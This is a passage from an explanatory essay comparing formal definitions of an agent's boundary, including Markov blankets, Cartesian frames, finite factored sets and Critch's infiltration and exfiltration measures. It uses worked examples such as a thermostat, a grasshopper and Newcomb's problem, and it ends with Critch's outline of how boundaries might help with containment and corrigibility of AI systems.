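*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tests possible blankets in the Gray–Scott model, where two chemicals react and diffuse and can form spots that copy themselves. The candidates included the flow of chemicals at a spot's boundary, the concentration there, and the concentrations in a nearby shell. Conditioning on the boundary's concentration removed only part of the dependence between inside and outside, and none of the candidates was an effective blanket. The test covers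 one model in one parameter regime, and other variables might do better. Still, it shows that a boundary that is easy to track through growth and division may not screen off the inside from the outside.

### Do two blankets always overlap in a blanket?

To explain how a blanket can have disconnected parts, Beck and Ramstead assert that the intersection of any two blankets is a blanket. A commenter made the same claim in reply to Demski, who answered with a grid of nine variables in three rows:

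a → b → c
d → e → f
g → h → i

Each variable also has an arrow to the one directly below it. By Pearl's rule, the blanket of a consists of its children, b and d. The blanket of c consists of its parent b, its child f, and f's other parent, e. The two blankets share only b.

But b alone doesn't screen off a from the rest, because a also affects d directly. If a is a fair coin flip and b and d each copy it nine times in ten, then a and d still have 0.21 bits of mutual information given b. Arrows that avoid b connect all eight remaining variables, so b doesn't separate any other two groups either, unless the probabilities happen to cancel. The blankets of a and i have no variables in common, and the empty set is a blanket only if the inside and the outside are already independent.

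The claim is false as stated, but if every combination of values is possible, the intersection of two blankets *of the same variable* is also a blanket of that variable. To get disconnected blankets, we should take the union. The union of the blankets of a and c is {b, d, e, f}, which screens off a and c from g, h and i. The error doesn't undermine the experiments, because the algorithm never intersects blankets.

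### The same grasshopper as a frame

A Cartesian frame avoids Eisenstat's argument because its possible worlds don't need to specify which cell the grasshopper is in. They can specify only where the light shines from and whether the grasshopper ends up in sun or shade.

| | Light on the left | Light on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Hop towards the light | left, sun | right, sun |
| Hop away from the light | left, shade | right, shade |
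| Always hop left | left, sun | right, shade |
| Always hop right | left, shade | right, sun |

This is the four-row umbrella table with new labels. The grasshopper can observe the light and can control whether it ends up in the sun. The frame stays the same whichever way the grasshopper hops, because the frame's rows are policies rather than places.

The frame's boundary can also differ from the skin. Hunger is inside the grasshopper's body, but if the grasshopper can't choose whether to be hungry, its hunger belongs in the columns with the light. A frame whose worlds also included hunger would have four columns, one for each combination of light and hunger. A grasshopper that could choose its response to each combination separately would have 2⁴ = 16 rows.

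To represent a change in the boundary, we have to change the frame. Garrabrant defines four operations for doing this:

| Operation | Change to the frame | Example with the grasshopper |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | Delete some of the agent's options | It will always end up in the sun, so only "hop towards the light" remains |
| Assuming | Delete some of the environment's options | The light is on the left, so one column remains and the four rows merge into two |
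| Externalizing | Give part of the agent's choice to the environment | Mud may cover its eyes, so the environment determines whether its hop can depend on the light |
| Internalizing | Give part of the environment's choice to the agent | It gains control of the light, so it can bring about any of the four worlds |

Deleting the meteor column in the umbrella example was assuming, and moving Yosef's first digit to the environment's side was externalizing. Swapping the agent and the environment turns committing into assuming and externalizing into internalizing.

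Externalizing can represent the loss of a sense. We first sort the four rows into two groups, one in which the hop depends on the light ("towards" and "away") and one in which it doesn't ("always left" and "always right"). The environment now determines the group, by covering the grasshopper's eyes with mud or leaving them clear. The grasshopper chooses in advance which row to follow from each group, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 options. The environment also has four, one for each combination of clear or muddy eyes with light from the left or right.

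In the new frame, the light is no longer observable. To observe it, the grasshopper would need, for example, an option that goes towards the light when it is on the left and away from it when it is on the right. With clear eyes, that option always hops left, and it now belongs to the other group. The grasshopper also can't ensure that it ends up in the sun, because with muddy eyes each of its rows leads to shade for one position of the light.

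This is consistent with Garrabrant's theorem that an agent never loses the ability to observe as time passes. The theorem covers the case where we externalize facts that the worlds record, such as Yosef's first digit, but the worlds in the grasshopper's table don't record the mud.

The new frame shows what the grasshopper can still do, but not when or why its eyes stopped working. An insect splashed with mud a second ago and one born blind could have the same table. The mathematics also doesn't determine that the tables before and after the mud describe the same insect. We decided that when we labelled the rows. The imagined conversation with Demski mentions Cartesian frames among the frameworks that he didn't think solved the problem of following an agent through space.

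Probabilities can help show when the change happened. While the grasshopper sees and always hops towards the light, the direction of its hops and the direction of the light share 1 bit of information. Once mud covers its eyes, they share 0 bits, whether it hops at random or always to the left. Someone who recorded enough hops could estimate when they stopped depending on the light, but would first need a way to recognise the grasshopper in each recording.

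## Deterministic dependence

A Markov blanket is defined by probabilities, which describe a dependence only where something varies. For example, a record of hops can show when the grasshopper went blind only because the light keeps changing sides. If the light were always on the left, a sighted grasshopper and a blind one that always hops left would leave the same record. So we should expect the definition to miss some dependences in systems with little or no noise, such as computer programs.

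### When every variable screens off every other

If each variable in the chain E → P → V → A instead copies the one before it without error, only two states have nonzero probability, 0000 and 1111, at one half each. Any two of the variables share 1 bit of information, but they share 0 bits given any third, as with the perfect thermostat.

P still screens off V from E, but E also screens off V from P, and A screens off V from both. V therefore has three minimal blankets, {P}, {A} and {E}, whereas in the noisy chain it had only {P, A}. By this test, the external world E qualifies as the agent's boundary just as well as its sensor P does.

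The evidence weakens gradually as the noise decreases. Suppose someone wrongly thinks V lies between E and P. In the noisy chain, E and P still share 0.21 bits given V, so the mistake can be detected. If each copy goes wrong once in a thousand times, they share about 0.009 bits, and with perfect copying they share none.

An experimenter can still find the order by setting variables by hand. If she sets P to 1 while E is 0, then V and A become 1 and E stays at 0. If she sets V, only A changes.

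The more we know about the world, the less able the statistical test is to tell good boundaries from bad ones. If the world follows a deterministic rule and we know its starting state, only one history is possible, so no two variables share any information. Infiltration and exfiltration are then zero for every division of the world, and even half the thermostat together with half the cat would count as having a perfect boundary. In a deterministic world, a boundary can fail Critch's test only if the observer doesn't know the exact starting state.

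### A leak with zero infiltration

Suppose a thermostat's sensor correctly copies the room's state at each step, but a fault makes the relay copy the room's state directly and ignore the sensor. This breaks Critch's condition that the environment may affect the interior only through P.

Now suppose the room is either always cold or always warm, with equal probability, and the thermostat has settled. We can already infer the room's state from the reading, so seeing the room as well wouldn't help us predict the relay, and infiltration is 0 bits. A thermostat with sound wiring would produce the same histories, so no quantity calculated from them could distinguish the two.

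If the room sometimes changes, the reading lags one step behind it, and the leak begins to show:

| Chance that the room changes at each step | Infiltration of the faulty thermostat |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1/10 | 0.47 bits |
| 1/100 | 0.08 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits |

The wiring is the same in all four rows. For the sound thermostat, infiltration is zero in all of them.

If the experimenter holds an ice cube against the sensor in a warm room, the working relay switches to its cold setting and the faulty one stays at warm. This shows that the faulty relay doesn't respond to the sensor, but neither would a jammed relay. So the experimenter leaves the ice in place and alternately cools and heats the room, and the faulty relay switches with the room's temperature.

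In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch computes both measures under "any given distribution over world histories". One critic in an online discussion objected to this freedom. His example is a glider in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life. If the glider drifts alone through an empty world, many arbitrary divisions of the world will have low infiltration and exfiltration. He expects that including histories in which the glider meets bullets and other patterns would rule out these divisions, but someone has to choose the histories. He concluded that a definition should start from the stable mechanisms in a world, such as a gun that fires bullets, and test boundaries by intervening.

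A defender of Critch can reply that real rooms do change temperature, and that a complete distribution over histories already contains everything nature does to a system. The critic himself made this point. The reply works only if there is one correct distribution, and even then the leak may look tiny because the cases that reveal it are rare. I think the critic is right that interventions are a better way to test for a channel.

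But a warm room with a cold reading never occurs in this system. That combination has probability zero, so the conditional probability of what the relay would do is zero divided by zero, as with Emmy's untaken actions. The answer has to come from an experiment or a causal model. So in a deterministic system, a blanket requires facts about what would have happened, and a Cartesian frame consists of such facts.

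### Why causal graphs miss some independences

The blankets are not unique because a rule called intersection fails. Under this rule, if V is independent of P given A, and independent of A given P, then V is independent of the two together. The rule holds whenever every combination of values has positive probability. In the noiseless chain, P = 1 with A = 0 never occurs, and the rule fails. V is independent of each variable given the other, yet either one alone determines V. The blankets {P} and {A} have no variables in common, and the empty set isn't a blanket.

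The independences we read off a causal graph always obey intersection. We read them off with a criterion called *d-separation*, which checks whether the known variables block every path between two nodes. A known node blocks any path through it, unless both arrows on the path point into that node, as the arrows from the relay and the override button point into the heater. The path from the relay through the heater to the button is blocked until we learn something about the heater or its effects.

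*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that no causal graph represents exactly. Let X be a list of measurements, Y their average, and Z the average plus some noise. Once we know the average, the individual measurements give no more information about Z. Once we know the measurements, the average gives no more information either, because we can calculate it from them. But Z does depend on the measurements and the average together. This violates the intersection property, which d-separation always satisfies, so no graph has d-separations that match these independences.

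Deterministic dependence arises whenever we describe a system at two levels, because the higher-level variables are functions of the lower-level ones. The temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and Wentworth's variables that travel with the grasshopper are functions of the regions it might occupy.

Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended d-separation in 1990 to cover nodes that are exact functions of their parents. Their criterion, *D-separation* with a capital D, treats such a node as known once its parents are known. Suppose two unreliable relays read one sensor that perfectly reports the state of a room. Given the state of the room, the relays are independent. D-separation gives this result but d-separation doesn't, because the path between the relays runs through the sensor, which has not itself been observed.

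D-separation accounts for determinism only from causes to effects. In the noiseless chain, A also determines P, so E and V are independent given A, but D-separation misses this. Garrabrant and colleagues also conclude that D-separation misses some independences.

### Frames without noise

A Cartesian frame contains no probabilities, so removing the noise doesn't change it. The frame can still fail to distinguish the faulty thermostat from the working one. Each cell in this table shows the relay's setting, and the worlds also include the room and the reading.

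| | Cold room, cold reading | Warm room, warm reading | Warm room, cold reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reading | cold | warm | cold |
| Copy the room | cold | warm | warm |

The two rows differ only in the last column, so without it the biextensional collapse would merge them into one option. To include that column, we only have to accept that someone could put ice on the sensor, however unlikely that is. We don't need a distribution in which it happens often enough to show up.

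The frame doesn't classify "copy the room" as a leak because it has no separate place for a sensor, so responding directly to the room is just another option for the agent. Critch's four coordinates make it possible to say that the influence bypassed the sensor.

An experimenter can justify the last column by putting ice on the sensor. The second row is harder to justify, because a properly wired deterministic thermostat never follows it.

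### Newcomb's problem in both formalisms

A predictor makes this harder because the environment depends on which row the agent will choose. Garrabrant and colleagues used Newcomb's problem to introduce the matrix underlying a frame. Suppose the small sum in that problem is $1,000 and the large one is $1,000,000.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
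| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But if the predictor is never wrong, nobody ever takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, or takes both and finds the opaque box full, so two of the four cells never occur. A Cartesian frame must have a world for every pair of agent and environment options, so anyone who uses this table claims that those two worlds are possible in some sense.

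We can make the rows and columns independent again by letting each column represent one way the predictor might respond to what it learns about the agent.

| | Fills the box if she'll take one | Always fills it | Never fills it | Fills the box if she'll take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

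If we assume the predictor is accurate, only the left-hand column remains. Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. The player also controls whether the opaque box is full, which in the earlier table was a fact about the environment.

So the two frames lead to opposite choices, and the mathematics of frames doesn't determine which one to use. That depends on what we count as the agent. The boxes' contents are already fixed if the agent is the woman standing in front of them, but not if the agent is the way she makes decisions, which the predictor has also worked through.

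Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the latter view. As *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes it, an agent following this theory draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function as it does. Critch objects that this leaves open how two nearly identical algorithms could tell that they are running essentially the same function. In his view, the theory moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space into the space of algorithms.

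Gary Drescher's version of the problem makes both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the large box if it expects her to take only that box on seeing it full. If it is always right, her four policies lead to these results:

| Policy | What happens |
|---|---|
| Always take one | The box is full, and she gets $1,000,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | The box is full, and she gets $1,000,000 |
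| Both if full, one if empty | The box is empty, and she gets $0 |
| Always take both | The box is empty, and she gets $1,000 |

She can see whether the box is full. But she can also ensure that it is full or prevent it from being full, so by Garrabrant's theorem she can't observe it. To observe it, she would need a policy that behaves like "always take both" if the box is full and like "always take one" if it is empty. Her closest policy is the third, under which the box is never full.

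To apply a Markov blanket to the original problem, let V be the player's inclination, which determines her choice, and suppose she is equally likely to incline either way. If the predictor is perfect, her inclination, her choice and the contents of the box always agree, as in the noiseless chain. Each variable then screens off the other two from each other, and the statistics are equally consistent with the contents of the box causing her choice.

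Critch's measures are more informative because they follow the steps in time. If the predictor scans her brain before she has done anything that reveals her inclination, exfiltration at that step is 1 bit. If she has already truthfully announced her choice, and the announcement is still part of A, exfiltration is zero even if the predictor ignores the announcement and scans her brain. To expose this hidden outward leak, we would have to get her to announce a false choice and see whether the predictor is fooled.

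### Histories and structural independence

Garrabrant proposed finite factored sets in 2021, partly to handle variables that determine one another. Garrabrant and colleagues restated the theory in 2024 in terms of factored space models. A factored space is a set of states with a chosen factorization, and each factor is a separate source of randomness. A distribution factorizes over the space if the factors are independent under it. Every variable is a function of the state, so the theory treats a variable and a function of that variable in the same way.

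The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories share no factors.

Let the factors be two coin tosses, X and Z, and let X⊕Z be 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. The history of X is {X}, and the history of X⊕Z is {X, Z}. These histories overlap, so X and X⊕Z are not structurally independent. But if Z is fair, they are statistically independent, since the coins match half the time whichever way X lands. If Z lands 0 with probability 0.51, the coins match with probability 0.51 when X is 0 and 0.49 when X is 1, so X and X⊕Z are dependent. Garrabrant and colleagues bias X instead, but X and X⊕Z stay independent as long as Z is fair. X and Z are independent however we weight the coins.

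Conditioning on an event can make independent factors dependent. For example, the relay and the override button become dependent once we know that the heater is running, so the relay's history given that event must also include the button. In general, a variable's history given an event must determine the variable within that event. Conditioning adds the requirement that the event must not make factors in the history dependent on factors outside it. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories are disjoint given every value of Z.

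By the main theorem, X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are statistically independent given Z in *every* distribution that factorizes over the space. Checking all the factorizing distributions close to a given one is enough, because independence means that a polynomial in the probabilities is zero, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

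This handles the average correctly. Given the average, the history of the measurements contains only their own factors, and the history of Z contains only the noise. Given the measurements, the average is constant, so its history is empty. The histories are disjoint in both cases, so both independences hold structurally.

In the noiseless chain, the answer depends on the model. One coin is enough to explain the data, so we could use a space with a single factor. E, P, V and A then all have the same history, and any one of them screens off the others, as in the statistics. We could instead use a recipe from *Factored Space Models* that turns a causal graph into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for every combination of its parents' values. P gets two factors, "what P would be if E were 0" and "what P would be if E were 1", and V and A also get two each. With E's own factor,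 the space has seven.

The histories of E, P, V and A then contain one, three, five and seven factors, and each history is contained in the next. P structurally screens off V from E, but V doesn't screen off P from E. Garrabrant calls a variable *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, so the model also recovers the order of the chain. But six of the seven factors never vary. They represent what would have happened in cases that don't arise, and we had to get that information from the causal graph.

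The same kind of model can be used to detect the thermostat's faulty wiring. When the thermostat has settled and the room doesn't change, the reading screens off the relay from the room statistically but not structurally. If the sensor errs one time in ten, the relay and the room share 0.47 bits of information given the reading, whereas with sound wiring they still share none.

### Recovering the order from data

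Garrabrant hopes more broadly to infer the order of variables from probabilities without starting from a graph. Suppose a room is cold three days in ten, and its sensor is wrong one time in ten whether the room is cold or warm. Whether the reading matches the room is then independent of the room's temperature, but not of the reading, because a cold reading is correct about 79% of the time and a warm one about 95%. If the independence from the room's temperature is structural, a proof by Garrabrant implies that the temperature comes before the reading in every factored model of the data. Pearl's method can't infer this order from the temperature and the reading alone, because it doesn't treat "whether they match" as a variable.

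If the room is cold half the time, however, matching is independent of the reading as well. It can't be structurally independent of both the room and the reading, because its history would have to lie within theirs and also be disjoint from them. Its history would then be empty, and matching would be constant. Garrabrant raises the same problem for four equally likely states and calls it a major obstacle to inferring cause and effect among logical statements. If the sensor is perfect, the reading always matches the room, so there is no variation in matching to learn from. The method can represent exact dependence, but it can't be used to infer the order without some noise.

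### Frames and interventions in factored sets

Garrabrant regards a factored set with two factors, together with a function from its states to worlds, as in effect a Cartesian frame without a label for which factor is the agent. For the woman with the umbrella, the factors are her four policies and the weather, and the function maps the resulting eight states to four worlds.

He also uses the theory to define a new test of observation. An agent's choice observes an event if the choice is structurally independent of whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, is also structurally independent of everything the agent cares about. Drescher's transparent boxes fail the first condition, which agrees with the table above.

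Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* fails the other condition. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for a small sum. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her a large sum, provided she would have paid on tails. Her choice has no effect on the coin, but when it lands tails she can't safely ignore the heads case, because what she would do on tails affects what she receives on heads.

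Another definition explains why intervening on "the air wherever the grasshopper landed" was ambiguous. A variable is *counterfactable* if its value determines every factor in its history, so that there is only one way to change it. The temperature of the air around the grasshopper isn't counterfactable, because its history includes the light and the temperatures of both cells. But a variable can still be counterfactable *relative to* something else if it screens off its own history from that thing. The air temperature is counterfactable relative to the grasshopper's nerve, since the nerve responds the same way whether we heat the cell or move the insect, but it isn't counterfactable relative to the temperature of cell 3.

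These results all assume a given choice of factors. In a 2022 reply to Critch, Garrabrant wrote that finite factored sets had largely been an attempt to discover the one true underlying factorization, and that he no longer thought things would be that simple.

He added that the theory cannot represent the direction in which two things are entangled. If one variable's history contains another's, we can at least say which variable comes first. But two histories may only overlap, as they would for two people who influence each other. The overlap shows that they share a source of randomness, but not which one is influencing the other. Critch's separate measures of infiltration and exfiltration distinguish the two directions, although they miss leaks that only an intervention would expose.

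## Which of the many boundaries is the agent's

In the examples of the thermostat, the grasshopper and the woman with the umbrella, we had already decided which part of the scene was the agent. Without that decision, both definitions accept a huge number of boundaries, including boundaries around things nobody would call agents.

### Rocks and gases

A rock in a field has a Markov blanket. The weather affects the temperature at its centre only by heating or cooling its surface. So if we have a record of the surface temperature, the weather gives no further information about the centre.

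A gas has even more blankets. Suppose ten molecules drift around a box without affecting one another, and we give each one of Critch's four labels: interior, active boundary, passive boundary or environment. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to do this. No molecule carries information about any other, so infiltration and exfiltration are zero under every labeling. Cartesian frames don't narrow the choice either, because we can use one molecule's possible positions as the rows and another's as the columns.

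One writer on AI alignment considered excluding such cases by limiting how much information crosses the boundary, with a lower limit to exclude rocks and an upper limit to exclude random noise. But the writer suspected that agency has no such sharp cutoffs, since people are also parts of families, companies and countries. A commenter replied that the rock's boundary isn't very robust anyway. A hammer blow destroys a rock but only injures a person, who acts to keep her internal states within the range she needs.

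The reply identifies a real difference, which is that skin heals and a cracked rock stays cracked. This isn't a difference in toughness, since a diamond might survive a blow that kills a person. But we learn about healing by hitting things and watching what they do next, and a Markov blanket calculated from undisturbed rocks and people wouldn't reveal it.

Critch's third condition, that a living system's decisions must keep its boundary going, seems designed for this problem, but he counts any function from the present interior and boundary to their next state as a decision rule. The law of heat conduction is such a function, and it fits the rock as long as the rock lasts. To exclude the rock, we have to ask whether its behaviour preserved the boundary or nothing happened to break it. A rock would probably survive if it conducted heat differently, but an animal would die if it never drank.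 That comparison requires alternative decision rules, which Critch's measures don't supply.

### Does the blanket belong to the model or to the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues call a blanket in a scientist's model a *Pearl blanket*, and one that is supposed to be a real boundary in the world a *Friston blanket*. They object that writers on the free energy principle rely on the mathematical credibility of Pearl blankets to support claims about Friston blankets.

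Proponents of the Markov blanket definition rely mainly on a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles move through a viscous "primordial soup" under short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces, and a third of them can't exert the electrochemical force on others. After the particles settle into a blob, Friston records which ones affect which electrochemically. He labels the eight most densely connected particles "internal" and finds their parents, children and co-parents, which make up the Markov blanket. In a picture of the soup, the blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane.

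The ring is less surprising than it looks, because particles that interact only at short range will have blankets made of nearby particles. Friston also left the Newtonian forces out of the table without saying why, and decided in advance how many particles the inside should contain. The blanket follows from the table and the choice of an inside, so Bruineberg and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat it as a property of the soup itself.

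Pearl's rule finds a blanket only after we choose which variables are inside. In the noisy chain E → P → V → A, if we choose the thermostat's relay V as the inside, the blanket is {P, A}. If we choose the sensor P instead, the blanket is {E, V}, and the relay becomes part of the sensor's boundary. The graph gives us no reason to prefer either choice.

Bruineberg and colleagues' example of the knee-jerk reflex shows that the resulting blanket may also be a poor boundary for an agent. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine are stimulated and make the leg kick. The patient's brain can send a command to the same neurons. If the brain's command is the inside, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is their other parent, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. If we choose the spinal neurons as the inside instead, the hammer and the brain's command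 are both their parents, so both count as sensory states. Someone else could also move the leg by kicking it, so that kick is in the blanket too. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the spinal neurons are then supposed to infer the doctor's intentions from the hammer.

We could answer that the model is too coarse, but then the boundary depends on how much detail we include. The hammer stretches a tendon, and adding the tendon to the model puts part of the patient between the hammer and the neurons. There is always a closer cause to add, down to the chemicals at the last synapse or the ions at the last gate. Scientists usually choose the model that explains the data most simply, but that choice depends on which data they have. For example, a brain scan that averages over many neurons can't support a model with a variable for each neuron.

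Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two uses of Markov blankets. In *inference with a model*, a scientist uses a model to estimate something she can't see, such as the brain activity behind a magnetic signal, and the blanket shortens her calculation. In *inference within a model*, one part of the modelled system is itself an agent making inferences about the other part, and the blanket is the agent's boundary. They think the second use is legitimate but needs additional assumptions about how the mathematics relates to reality, and those assumptions may be the source of all the interesting conclusions.

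Bruineberg and colleagues find that a 2019 paper by Ramstead, Kirchhoff, Constant and Friston treats boundaries both as something systems determine and as something researchers choose. The paper describes its method as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries", but later refers to "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that if researchers can place blankets at any scale from a cell to the universe, then blankets are useful instruments but can't be used to determine which boundaries are real.

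### What the defenders answered

In *The empire strikes back*, one of more than thirty commentaries published alongside the article, Ramstead (2021) denies that there are two kinds of blanket. He compares the blanket to the number 1, which is the same number among the natural numbers, where nothing lies between 1 and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. Likewise, he argues, Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are both Markov blankets, the first in a static network and the second in a system that changes over time.

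Pearl's and Friston's Markov blankets both rest on conditional independence, but Friston's version also sorts the blanket into sensory and active states and calls what lies behind it an agent or a self. The definition of conditional independence includes none of this, so it doesn't settle which boundary is an agent's.

Ramstead also replies that the free energy principle is physics, and that we can read physics instrumentally. On this view, every scientific model is literally false, and a good one is a useful fiction. Researchers can propose models of an organism's boundary and improve them by checking how well they account for the evidence. Beck and Ramstead later did something similar when they chose their labels by parsimony.

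This position is coherent, but it accepts one side of the dilemma. A biologist can use it to find the boundary that gives the best predictions from her measurements. She would need a further argument to show that the organism really ends there.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between the two readings. A researcher can start with a blanket as a mere tool and then add whatever matters for the boundary in question, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane. As the model includes more of the actual mechanisms, it becomes more reasonable to treat its boundary as approximating a real one. Seth and colleagues consider these additions part of the explanation, whereas Bruineberg and colleagues treat them as outside assumptions.

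Seth and colleagues also distinguish *being* a model from *having* one. A Watt governor uses spinning weights to regulate a steam engine, and one can describe it as inferring the engine's state. They say that the governor is at best a model of its environment in the eyes of an observer, while a brain that generates predictions and corrects them has a model. They think it is justified to say that a system has a model if saying so leads to new, testable predictions.

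That test would probably exclude the rock, because assuming that a rock has a model of the weather doesn't help us predict anything new about it. But the test is more useful for deciding which systems are interesting than for finding their boundaries. If a brain has a model, we still don't know whether the agent is the brain, the body, or the body plus glasses.

In the commentary *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) argues that blankets can be actual boundaries, but that this depends on how physics separates a system from its environment, and that this separation needs a metaphysical foundation. This comes close to conceding that the mathematics is not enough on its own. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, think that neither kind of blanket can settle where a mind ends, even once the two are distinguished.

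*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) suggests instead that an agent has to represent her own boundary, as well as the causes around her, to learn what her actions do. Someone who sees a cup move, for example, needs to know whether she pushed it. The blanket is then "in the eye of the beholder", and the beholder can be the agent herself. This is close to Garrabrant's starting point, since a frame also describes the world from the point of view of whoever is choosing.

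Another commentator rejected the dispute's premise that a general theory of agents should identify a single boundary, and argued that using extra assumptions to pick one doesn't make the choice arbitrary.

### Why one might expect several boundaries

Clark makes the most detailed case for this view in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, which answers the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. Hohwy uses Markov blankets to argue that the mind stops at the edge of the nervous system. In his account, the mind begins where the sense receptors deliver their input and ends where predictions about movement arrive, mainly in the spinal cord.

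Clark accepts that organisms have blankets but denies that any one of them is special. Each microbe in a person's body has its own blanket, for example, and the person could survive losing many of these microbes. A spider catches its food with a web that lies outside its body, and some birds swallow inert stones to grind their food. Clark thinks a notebook can play a similar role for someone who relies on it to remember addresses. Which boundary we emphasise depends on what we want to explain. For example, the boundary between an artificial lens and the nerves behind it might matter only to a surgeon.

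Hohwy objects that this multiplies agents. If the notebook is part of the mind, it is also an object that the mind represents, so there seem to be two overlapping agents in one organism. Clark replies with the case of a blind person's cane. While she uses the cane, evidence reaches her brain through it. If she loses it, it becomes an object she has to find. Clark concludes that we should think of a lasting agent as a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries, rather than identify it with a fixed boundary.

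Clark's best evidence comes from insects that undergo metamorphosis. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, while a butterfly flies, drinks nectar and mates, so no single stable blanket fits both. If being an agent meant keeping one blanket, the caterpillar's transformation would count as its destruction. Clark suggests that the agent is the whole life cycle, which evolution selected and the insect's genes control.

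This seems right about insects, but we join the caterpillar to the butterfly because we know the life cycle. A researcher who had only the two Markov blankets would have no reason to join them, or to separate this caterpillar from the next one on the leaf.

On Clark's view, the boundary depends on which question we ask, but that doesn't make it a matter of taste. Once we have chosen a question, people can be wrong about the answer. The web belongs on the list of parts a spider needs to catch flies, whatever we would prefer, though it probably doesn't belong on the list of parts that can feel pain. More data won't settle a disagreement about which question to ask, however.

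### Letting a program look for agents

Someone could avoid choosing in advance by letting a program search. In December 2025, a member of an online AI alignment forum published code that looks for agents in a table of numbers recorded over time, without any labels saying what the numbers measure. It works in five steps:

1. Keep only the variables that are active enough.
2. Sort them into N clusters, so that variables with a lot of mutual information end up together.
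3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, tolerating up to ε bits of remaining mutual information between inside and outside.
4. If the tests fail, reduce N and return to step 2.
5. Label each variable in a cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treat all the others as external to that cluster.

The author tested it on simulated agents, which are simple machines that switch between a few states while sharing an environment. The code also generates the data, so the author knew how many agents there should be.

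Machines that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into a single agent. To see how the threshold ε affects this, suppose two robots usually charge from their own supplies, but on one step in ten they compete for a shared charger, and a fair coin decides which of them gets it. Both can sense when they are competing. On those steps, knowing whether one robot charged tells us whether the other did, which is 1 bit of information. The average is 0.1 bits per step, so the robots are one agent if ε = 0.05 and two if ε = 0.2.

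The procedure also tends to merge clusters, because it responds to every failed test by allowing fewer of them. If N falls to one, nothing is left outside and the test can't fail. The author concluded that a real agent's boundary won't be perfectly tight, and will lie where the agent can have effective policies linking inputs to outputs. This criterion is sensible, but it relies on policies, which a frame includes from the start and a blanket doesn't.

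Solar panels in different places that all responded to sunlight in the same way were classed as one agent. The author found this counterintuitive at first but later accepted it. Functional decision theory would also group things that run the same function, so the result isn't absurd. But covering one panel with a cloth would not affect the others. The recording contained no such event, so it couldn't show that the panels were separate.

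The program also misclassified variables that rarely changed, so the author rewrote the simulated machines to avoid rare changes. But a real fire alarm might stay silent for the whole recording. The program can also draw boundaries in the wrong places if the recording leaves out a common cause. The author says the method doesn't yet find agents in real-world data. The experiment included no interventions, though the author notes that people often identify agents by prodding something to see whether it evades them.

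### Several frames at once

A Cartesian frame has no ε and no search, and Garrabrant wants to be able to use several frames at once. Suppose the two robots now have only the shared charger, and each chooses whether to visit it in the morning or the afternoon. If they choose the same time, neither gets charged.

| | Second robot: morning | Second robot: afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot: morning** | neither charges | both charge |
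| **First robot: afternoon** | both charge | neither charges |

In this frame, the first robot can't ensure that both get charged, because each of its rows contains a failure. If we treat the pair as one agent, the four cells become four rows in a single column, and the pair can ensure it. Both frames are correct, and comparing them shows what the robots would gain by coordinating. A program that had to report either one agent or two would lose this information.

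But, as with the atmosphere that "chose" whether to trap sunlight, we can relabel the table so that it describes two gas molecules, each on the left or the right of a box. A molecule with only the rows "left" and "right" can't observe where the other one is. This isn't enough to disqualify it as an agent, because it would observe the other's position perfectly if we added the rows "go to the same side as the other molecule" and "go to the opposite side". We leave those rows out because we know, from outside the frame, that molecules don't follow such policies.

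The objection that frames can't identify whether an agent is present has force because every grouping of things has a frame. Allowing several boundaries isn't the problem, since a theory of blankets could accept several too. The blanket test is weak, as the rock and the gas show, but some groupings fail it. With enough noise and variety in the data, a grouping of half a thermostat and half a cat will fail because its inside and outside will still be statistically dependent given the proposed blanket.

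## Boundaries in AI safety proposals

Under these safety proposals, AI systems should not breach the boundaries people already care about, mainly their own. A boundary drawn around parts of unrelated objects doesn't need protection.

Critch wants to use boundaries in some of the places where AI researchers usually use preferences. An AI system can only infer a person's preferences from her behavior, but several observers can count the bits crossing a boundary and agree on the total. We can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without first working out what it prefers.

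### Critch's eight problems

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* names eight problems in AI alignment, and Critch later sketched what boundaries could add to each.

| Problem | The aim | What boundaries would add |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Let an AI system affect the world only through a few channels | Define the box by the flow of information, whatever the system wants |
| Corrigibility | Build a system that cooperates when its makers correct it | The system opens its own boundary to them and doesn't disturb their thinking about whether to correct it |
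| Mild optimization | Stop a system optimising more than it has to | "Enough" often means enough to keep some living system working |
| Impact regularization | Penalise harmful side effects | "Too much" often means breaching a living system's boundary |
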